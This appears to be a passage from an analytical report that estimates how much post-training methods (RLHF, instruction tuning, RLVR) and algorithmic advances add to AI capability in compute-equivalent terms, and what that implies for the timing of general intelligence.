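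The reported gains are above 130 on three other tests (TruthfulQA and two tests of summarising) and small or absent on many more. The gains above 130 are weaker evidence than they seem, because GPT-3 hardly improved with size on these tests. On one TruthfulQA measure, the share of answers that are true, the untuned model with 1.3 billion weights scored 31.2%, the untuned model with 175 billion scored 28.4%, and the small InstructGPT scored 29.7%. By the lower-bound rule, the small model would have had a gain above 130 without any technique. On summaries, GPT-3's score rose only from 0.182 to 0.196 over the same range of sizes, so the small InstructGPT, which scored 0.214, needed only a slight improvement to overtake the largest GPT-3. For every model, the published scores on the two summarising tests are also identical, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

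The InstructGPT estimates are easier to judge beside those for other techniques.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pre-training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Above 3,900 on following instructions, above 130 on three other tests, none on many | 0.31% | Unchanged |
| Tool use (Toolformer) | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
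| Chain-of-thought prompting | Above 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| Further training on cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science and engineering, above 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Imitating a larger model's explanations (Orca) | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Access to a translation system did not improve Toolformer's translations. A technique can also produce a large gain without being able to improve the best models. Orca, a model with 13 billion weights, learned from answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This method helps smaller models catch up, but it always needs a stronger model to learn from.

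These estimates each apply to only one test, and they may be too high. Researchers tend to publish results on tests where their technique does well, and Davidson and colleagues usually keep the highest estimate for each test. Their lower bounds also assume that the larger model made good use of its compute. The chain-of-thought estimate, however, came from PaLM, a family of Google models whose largest member was trained on too little text for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with models that were probably better trained, they found gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests.

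On the eighth test, a set of algebra problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised the larger model's score by more than ten percentage points. Yet the estimate for this test was 0.05, which would mean that the prompting was equivalent to cutting training compute by 95%. The estimate isn't meaningful because the larger model scored lower than the smaller one without chain-of-thought prompting.

### Style, hidden abilities and new skills

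One sign of elicitation is that a better prompt gets a similar result from the base model, which was partly true of GPT-3. People preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. By the reward model's formula, those rates correspond to leads of about 1.7 and 0.9 points, so as a rough measure, the prompt alone closed about half the gap. In one example, InstructGPT explained the purpose of a list in a short program, although code made up very little of its tuning data. GPT-3 could answer the same question about half the time.

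OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares exam results before and after RLHF. On multiple-choice questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%, though scores rose on some exams and fell on others. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability in exams came mainly from pre-training. The comparison is good evidence that RLHF added little of the knowledge these questions require. But multiple-choice exams don't test most of what RLHF is meant to improve, such as writing a clear answer of the right length. OpenAI also did not publish the details of the training.

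In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this view into a general claim, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to tune a model. To test this, they tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion weights, on only 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 from online forums and similar sites and wrote the other 250 themselves, all in the style of a helpful assistant.

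Raters then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They judged its answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google's Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. In experiments with a smaller LLaMA, more varied prompts and better answers helped, but simply adding more examples did not.

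Only the Alpaca comparison starts from the same base model. The 65% against DaVinci003 reflects any difference between LLaMA and OpenAI's base model as well as the difference in tuning, so it is weak evidence about the value of RLHF itself. Raters also preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of cases. Still, the experiment shows that a strong base model can become a usable assistant without RLHF and with very little data. This supports the writer in the RLHF discussion who thought that good example dialogues would have produced much the same improvement. Ouyang and colleagues provide evidence against that view, since their raters clearly preferred the model with RLHF to the one trained only on demonstrations, and both started from GPT-3.

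Preference ratings are a poor test of whether tuning adds skills. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) compared them with tests that have definite answers in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained one copy of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. On new problems of the same kind, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to choose between the two copies' answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. GPT-4o may be a worse judge of mathematics than a careful person, but the result casts doubt on any claim about ability that is based on which answer reads better.

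Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, as Zhou and colleagues would predict. Reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands. Across mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps, accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* as a power law,

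*P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*)

where *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. Under this law, every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, so performance does not level off after the first thousand examples.

This counts against the idea that tuning teaches only style, but it doesn't prove that the reasoning was new. Practice may have made an unreliable skill more reliable, and the number of correct answers can't distinguish that from learning a new skill. The same problem appears in another experiment from the study, which used questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3's training data ended. Tuning on multi-step questions, with no information about these events, raised accuracy on the direct questions from 8% to 32%. The model had presumably become better at using what it already knew, or at guessing.

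Later work partly supports the hypothesis. *ALMA* (2024) describes a tuning method that starts with fewer than 10,000 human-labelled examples and has the model generate the rest of its training data. After 11 rounds, a Llama 3 base model came close to Meta's tuned version on five tests of how well a model responds to requests. Other AI models scored these tests, and their judgements may have the same weakness that Raghavendra and colleagues found in GPT-4o's.

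*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tests this more directly. It separates the superficial part of what a model learns in tuning, adds only this part to the base model, and compares the result with the fully tuned model on mathematics, safety, toxicity and truthfulness. The superficial part accounted for much of the improvement, especially in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but not all of it.

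*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes elicitation as a dominant view of instruction tuning. It cites earlier findings that tuning mainly changes stylistic words, and that forcing new facts into a model at this stage makes it invent things more often. These findings fit the pattern in the earlier comparisons, where instruction tuning and RLHF seem to add little knowledge but change behaviour a great deal. Their effect on reasoning depends on the training examples, and general chat examples improve mathematics much less than an equal number of worked solutions. Developers now also train reasoning with RLVR, so a finding about human feedback may not hold for post-training as a whole.

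### From a measured gain to a date

By the definition used here, InstructGPT is clearly a capability-enhancing advance. The same base model became much more useful with less than 2% extra compute, and the result held across different raters, prompts and model sizes.

The displacement formula gives very different shifts in the date of general intelligence depending on which of Davidson and colleagues' estimates for InstructGPT is used. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, a gain of 3,900 would bring the date forward by about 3.1 years and a gain of 130 by 1.8 years, while the estimate of no gain would leave it unchanged. Nobody knows how closely a preference rating or a summarising test tracks the abilities that models still need for general intelligence. The rating is probably the worst guide, because people may prefer an answer that is no better reasoned. Even the more modest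 estimate for chain-of-thought prompting is unstable. A gain of 9 implies a shift of about ten months, and a gain of 1.4, which is typical of the repeated calculation, implies about six weeks.

If tuning only brings out what a base model learned in pre-training, it cannot add new abilities, and general intelligence may still require a larger or different base model. In that case, a gain of 130 on a test doesn't mean that the field is 130 times closer in compute. Tuning that improves reasoning itself could contribute more directly, and the results on mathematics leave this possibility open.

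The date also depends on when a rival would have developed RLHF, and comparing GPT-3 with InstructGPT cannot show that. LIMA suggests that a simple substitute was available, which would shorten the delay without RLHF. But Zhou and colleagues ran the LIMA experiment in 2023, when they had a newer base model and successful chat assistants to learn from. A laboratory in 2021 would have had to work out for itself what a good assistant's answers look like.

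The comparison also does not measure the commercial effect. Raters' strong preference for InstructGPT suggests that many people would want to use such a model and that some would pay for it. But the experiment did not include customers or investors, so it cannot show how much investment followed or how much of it would have come anyway.

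## Controlled comparisons of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether each answer is right, so training does not depend on preference ratings. This makes comparing a base model with its RLVR-trained copy a better test of whether post-training adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable.

### How a program supplies the reward

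A round of RLVR starts with a problem whose answer the developer knows, or with a programming task that comes with tests. The model writes a group of attempts, often eight or sixteen, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the tests on the code, and assigns a reward *r* of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then adjusts the weights so successful attempts become more likely and failed ones less likely.

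In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used version, the size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an *A* of about +2.6 and each failure gets −0.4. If seven succeed, each success gets only +0.4. Rare successes therefore have the strongest effect. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

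A checking program is harder to exploit than the reward model that RLHF uses, and it needs no training on human judgements. But it usually checks only the result, so flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right number earns the full reward. It also works only where a program can verify success, which rules out most essays and business decisions.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed early on that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can work without human examples of reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model and skipped instruction tuning. Other groups then repeated the procedure on smaller open models. In one of Yue and colleagues' own experiments, 150 training steps raised Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 34.5% to 74.4% on MATH500, a set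 of 500 mathematics problems.

Some of that 40-point gain probably comes from better presentation of answers. Yue and colleagues gave the base model no solved examples, and without them base models often produced badly formatted or meaningless answers. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a more lenient rule for locating the final answer raised their base model's score on every benchmark. They attribute part of the early gain from RLVR to better instruction following.

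### Success in one attempt and in many

To find out whether training adds ability, researchers let both models try each problem many times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large *k*, the score measures the share of problems the model can solve within a practical number of attempts.

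Suppose a base model takes a test with two problems and solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90%. The second rate may stay at 2%, or it may fall to zero because training makes the model abandon the unusual approach that sometimes worked.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 58% | 99.7% |
| Trained, second problem still at 2% | 46% | 59% | 99.7% |
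| Trained, second problem at zero | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Both trained models are almost three times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt. With 256 attempts, one is no better than the base model, and the other solves half as many problems as the base model.

This example also shows how the loss can happen. If *p* is 2%, all eight attempts in a training group fail about 85% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that on such borderline problems a model can settle on a wrong approach before training samples the rare correct one.

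A high pass@256 has little practical value unless something can pick out the correct attempt. Yue and colleagues use it only to look for the limits of a model's reasoning. For most users, the large gain at pass@1 matters far more.

### Where base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on mathematics. For programming and for problems with pictures, they started from instruction-tuned models. In all these comparisons, they report that the trained model scores higher at small *k*, but the starting model overtakes it once *k* reaches the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of scientific and mathematical questions, the 32-billion-weight base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

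They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tracked its performance during training on 821 others and on MATH500.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
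| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely changed. The next 300 steps added 3.2 points to pass@1 on Omni-MATH but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, narrowing the range of problems the model could solve. By the end, the trained model solved about 43 fewer problems than the base model within 256 attempts. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three left pass@256 slightly above the base model's on Omni-MATH, and all six did on MATH500. Their main claim, that the base model does better at large *k*, is therefore a little too strong for this experiment.

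Results on individual problems show more directly how few new problems the models could solve after training. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one part of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

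A model given hundreds of attempts might reach a correct number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results showed the same pattern, and lucky guesses are very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests. In a further check of only two problems, the trained model's solutions were ones the base model was already likely to write.

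Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a stronger one, as with Orca, had a different effect. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every *k*.

### Experiments that found new solutions

Chen and colleagues argue that a model can make real gains even while its pass@256 falls. Standard training samples about eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the best estimate of the model's success rate on that problem is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about one in 10¹⁵. Further training on the problem therefore cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers more alike, so that it stops solving some other problems.

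Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

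A variant of the method that gives most weight to unsolved problems raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The competition has 30 problems, so the improvement is three more problems solved. The experiments used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

In Chen and colleagues' results, the GRPO-trained model solved 39.6% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, in one attempt, while the base model solved 38.5% in two. On MATH500, the figures were 77.5% and 76.2%. For this model, RLVR helped about as much as a second attempt would have, provided that someone could tell which attempt was right.

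Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 about 77% of the time, and training that raises its success rate to 1% will seem to have created the ability. Yue and colleagues also point out that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. The practical question is how far training can raise the chance of a solution that the base model would almost never produce.

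Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game about sorting robots, into a new programming language so that no solutions could be in the pre-training data. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, solved none of the test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass-or-fail training made no progress because every attempt scored zero. They then rewarded the model for the share of tests each program passed, before switching back to pass-or-fail rewards. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. Then performance rose abruptly, and the trained model solved the whole family.

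Partial credit and long training made the difference, and many RLVR experiments use neither. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, an earlier project where prolonged training let a model solve letter puzzles that its base model did badly on. They conclude that reinforcement learning can either sharpen a model's existing skills or teach it new procedures, depending on the rewards, the problems and the training schedule.

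Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols according to fixed rules, so that a program could check every step. The model then had to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the ordinary step-by-step route was too long to fit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterward, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. The experiment can't show exactly what the model learned.

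The model trained with reinforcement learning had learned valid shortcuts. For example, it combined a rule that turns *ae* into *c* with one that turns *bc* into *a*, and so turned *bae* directly into *a*. Its pre-training had included no such combined steps. A comparison model that only imitated its own successful attempts improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. Reinforcement learning did better partly because GRPO also uses failed attempts, making behaviour that appears mostly in them less likely.

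Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on the simplification of logic circuits. The starting model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the token limit but very few longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, using 16 attempts. With a higher token limit, a model might have reached the same answers by ordinary steps. The result is still good evidence that RLVR can assemble known steps into procedures that the model almost never used before.

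The way errors compound over long solutions helps reconcile these results with those of Yue and colleagues. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. If a solution takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole solution about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 99%, it succeeds 37% of the time. Training can therefore enable a model to solve problems it almost never solved before, without teaching it any new kind of step.

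The starting model still has to know the steps. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning combined skills successfully when earlier training had taught each one. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that practice at single steps was not enough. Their model reliably developed shortcuts only if its pre-training had often presented reductions in sequence rather than in isolation. The gain from RLVR depends on the base model, so it makes little sense to assign the technique one fixed compute-equivalent gain.

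Two other studies report broader improvement than pass@*k* comparisons on mathematics suggest. *KARL* (2026) trains agents to work with knowledge sources. One attempt by its trained model matched the best of eight by the base model, GLM 4.5 Air, and two attempts beat the best of sixteen. But sixteen attempts is too few to rule out the crossover that Yue and colleagues observed at higher numbers of attempts. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora studied Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, and found that training helped with unfamiliar problems in ways that pass@*k* did not reveal.

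The sceptical view that RLVR mostly makes known steps more reliable still has support. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed which answers models produced without changing how they internally represented arithmetic errors. This does not conflict with the shortcut experiments, because a model can combine steps differently without representing arithmetic errors in a new way.

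### Longer reasoning and its cost

RLVR also teaches models to make good use of more tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued in October 2025 that this accounted for most of the improvement in reasoning models. In the example he analysed, training improved the model somewhat when the length of its reasoning stayed the same, but most of the gain came from letting its reasoning run about 30 times longer. The extra training added perhaps 1% to the cost of the base model, while the longer reasoning multiplies the cost of every answer by about 30.

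Ord then compared the two ways of spending more compute. OpenAI's published charts for o1 showed that reasoning 100 times longer raised its AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, which is half the slope on a logarithmic scale. If training compute grows by a factor *R*, the equivalent growth in reasoning length is therefore about

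*L* = √*R*

Ten times more reinforcement learning improves a model's performance as much as letting it reason about three times longer, and 10,000 times more improves it as much as reasoning 100 times longer. A later chart that extended to o3 fitted this rule, with performance rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold.

Reinforcement learning's low gain per unit of compute mattered little while it used a small share of the total. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute increases total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025. Ord estimated that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning, which no company could afford.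 Since he also thought that larger pre-training runs were bringing smaller benefits, he expected progress to slow and general intelligence to arrive later.

Commenters disputed several steps in Ord's argument. Some denied that pre-training had stalled. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had disappointed many users, but one commenter estimated that it used only about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4, well short of the roughly hundredfold increase between earlier generations. Another noted that the xAI chart had no numbers. The OpenAI charts also lack some numbers, and a slope measured mainly on one mathematics competition may not hold for other work.

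A more basic objection is that the square-root rule describes the training methods of 2024 and 2025. One commenter cited research in which simple methods reached a ceiling, while a more careful recipe kept improving predictably. Another replied, fairly, that nobody can forecast progress by assuming that someone will find a better method in time. Still, Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that some of the early inefficiency was avoidable. The share of training problems that the model already solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. A developer with a steady supply of harder problems would waste less compute on problems the model can already solve.

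Ord's analysis matters more for when general intelligence arrives than for how capable today's models are. RLVR still makes models more capable, because they can solve harder problems by reasoning longer, for nearly the same training cost. But a compute-equivalent gain leaves out the cost of each answer. If the first system able to do most intellectual work needs enormous amounts of reasoning for each task, it may be too expensive to replace many people or to run large numbers of research projects. The date would then depend on the price of computation as well as on training methods.

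### Transfer to other kinds of work

RLVR would be a general advance if practice at mathematics and code also improved work that no program can mark, such as choosing a research question or judging a legal argument. Experiments on transfer between checkable tasks give some reason for caution. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved models on familiar types of mathematics problem, with a gain of 56 points on one task about matrices. When problems required a new strategy, the only notable gain was 10 points, which came from easy cases that the model solved with its old method. On one matrix task where the base model already scored 70%, training lowered the score by 30 points.

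Sun and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained models to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Some training problems had rotating containers and others had rotating objects. The trained models could handle harder versions and, to some extent, problems that combined both kinds of rotation. They did much worse on special cases that called for a different idea, such as starting positions that make the motion repeat exactly. Abdulsalam and colleagues report more encouraging transfer. In seven of nine cases, their circuit model correctly applied a shortcut it had never seen or needed in training, though the shortcut closely resembled ones it had practised.

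A program can mark the answers to all of these tasks, so success on them doesn't show that a model will improve at work that requires judgement or taste. The model might carry over useful habits, such as checking its work and trying another approach after a failure, but might still lack a reliable way to tell whether an essay or a plan had improved. If transfer is weak, developers will have to build a separate source of reward for each kind of work, which some commentators take as a sign that general intelligence is further away.

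This evidence is harder to apply to frontier models because it comes from older ones. Yue and colleagues' April 2025 paper tested models with at most 32 billion weights. In 2026, Chen and colleagues and Abdulsalam and colleagues also experimented on small models from earlier generations. Ord's charts stop at GPT-5 and Grok 4. None of these comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra or its rivals of late 2026, and the leading companies often keep their training curves confidential. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer interaction with an environment might overcome the limits they found. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen faster since 2024, which is consistent with a large contribution from RLVR, but the index cannot separate that contribution from the effects of other changes.

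None of these experiments gives a value of *m* for the displacement formula, because they measure gains in attempts or newly solved problems rather than in training compute. Even if RLVR improves only checkable work, it could bring general intelligence closer, since writing and testing code is a large part of AI research. How much closer would depend on how much of the remaining research involves problems with a clear test of success.

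## Statistical studies of what has driven progress

Statistical studies divide the total improvement in AI models over many years among its possible causes, whereas a controlled comparison measures what a single technique adds. Compute is the easiest cause to measure. Researchers usually call the rest "algorithmic progress", although it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. The threefold yearly improvement included in *g*, the growth in effective compute in the displacement formula, comes from this remainder.

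### Separating algorithms from compute

Ho and colleagues collected test results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, and about 230 came with enough detail to use. Their measure was the loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from a model's size and data:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ

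Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are fitted constants. They then added time. In their version, a newer model performs as if it had more weights and more data than it really has, and both multipliers grow exponentially with its publication date. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. So if better methods double the effective weights every *T*₁ months and the effective data every *T*₂ months, effective compute doubles every *T* months, where

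1/*T* = 1/*T*₁ + 1/*T*₂

The researchers tested about 90 variants of the formula on models left out of the fit. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly improvements of 64-fold to 1.5-fold. Nearly all of the gain came from better use of data. The method cannot separate the effect of cleaner text from that of networks that learned better from it.

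Compute still contributed more than algorithms. Between 2014 and 2023, physical compute for large models grew roughly a millionfold, while algorithmic progress had an estimated effect equal to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement between individual models to scale. The share due to algorithms also shrank over time, from 44% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM to 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

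The factor of 22,000 is an extrapolation, and no comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000. Larger budgets and better methods also tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the study's first author, accepts another serious criticism, that the formula wrongly assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower as a result.

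The trend looks smooth partly because the formula assumes a constant rate of progress. When Ho and colleagues let the rate change at the start of a chosen year, they found clearly faster progress after 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, but other cut-off years made little difference. Versions of the formula in which the benefit of scale changed over time fitted the data almost as well as the main one. The records are therefore consistent with either a steady supply of small improvements or a few large ones that became more valuable as models grew.

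### Why the largest gains grow with scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested the second possibility by training their own models for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first ran ablations, which means changing one component of a model at a time and measuring how much compute it then needs to reach the same loss. In a small transformer, they varied components such as the encoding of word order and the rule that adjusts the weights. Most of the changes affected the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A modern transformer with all the improvements was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

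Published estimates for three changes the study did not test are gains of about 2 times from mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each token, 3 times from better datasets, and 1.6 times from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the gains from the changes it did test gives a total of about 76, and 22,000 is 290 times larger.

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers, older-style transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, all below 30 million weights. For each design they fitted the avoidable part of the loss to a power of the training compute *C*:

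*L* − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−*a*)

The exponent *a* was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. A larger exponent means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements made since 2017 multiply efficiency by a roughly constant factor. The LSTM's exponent is much smaller, so its disadvantage grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about *C*^0.28. Each tenfold increase in its compute makes the gap 1.9 times wider. The transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the experiments, and extrapolation gives about 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017. A direct comparison on English-to-French translation, which Ho and colleagues cite, showed a similar 61-fold gain over a 2014 model.

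The other gain that changed with scale came from correcting a scaling law published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, which advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following it would use 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found with their Chinchilla model that weights and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Gundlach and colleagues used the published formulas to calculate how much compute the correction saved, assuming that developers had been following the old advice.

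At the compute budgets of 2023, the gains over an LSTM divide as follows. Because gains multiply, the shares are on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Move from LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes whose benefit stays constant with scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

These factors depend on a very long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ operations and the compute budgets of 2023 were about 10,000 times larger. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% can move the total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Researchers have also put far less effort into scaling LSTMs than transformers, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The ranking is more certain than the numbers, since the transformer and the rebalancing together accounted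 for most of the gain in every variant Gundlach and colleagues tried.

They consider their total to be within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate of 22,000, but that estimate covers nine years and theirs covers eleven. At the rate Ho and colleagues found, eleven years would bring a gain of about 93,000, which is 28 times the newer study's total. Either a good deal of progress came from sources the newer study left out, or the threefold rate is too high.

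When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, rising spending on compute can look like a series of algorithmic discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a company adopted a mixture-of-experts transformer and then changed only its budget, which rose each year, its algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year measured against LSTMs. They would show no improvement against ordinary transformers, because they would stay exactly twice as efficient. Some of the measured progress in algorithms may therefore be a delayed benefit of the transformer that developers get by buying more compute. This part of the progress would slow if spending on compute slowed.

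The transformer's effect on the date also looks much larger in this analysis. The earlier estimate, a delay of about 0.8 years without the transformer, used a gain of 7.2. The conference version of the study by Ho and colleagues raises that gain to 9.6, but their formula lets the transformer cut loss only by a fixed proportion, so its advantage hardly grows with scale. With a gain of 352, and physical compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a world limited to LSTMs would need ln 352 / ln 4.1, or about 4.2 years, to catch up with the models of 2023. The 25% variation gives a range of roughly three to six years. This is the delay if nobody finds a substitute, but a rival might have found one quickly.

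### What the innovations cost to find

The amount of compute used in the experiments behind a discovery gives some idea of how many rivals could have made it. To study whether limits on compute would slow research, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on. For each innovation, he added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

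| Innovation | Operations | Hardware, in trillions of operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm, which keeps signals inside the network at a stable size | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the transformer's main calculations | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory needs over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

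The transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight chips, and their experiments took about 1/8,000 of the compute that OpenAI later used to pre-train GPT-3. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any operations to develop, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware.

So a lack of compute did not stop other groups from inventing the transformer in 2017. Recognising its importance was harder, because an advantage that grows with scale looks smaller in small experiments. The mistake about model size and data lasted until 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that it lasted because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because exposing it took many expensive runs.

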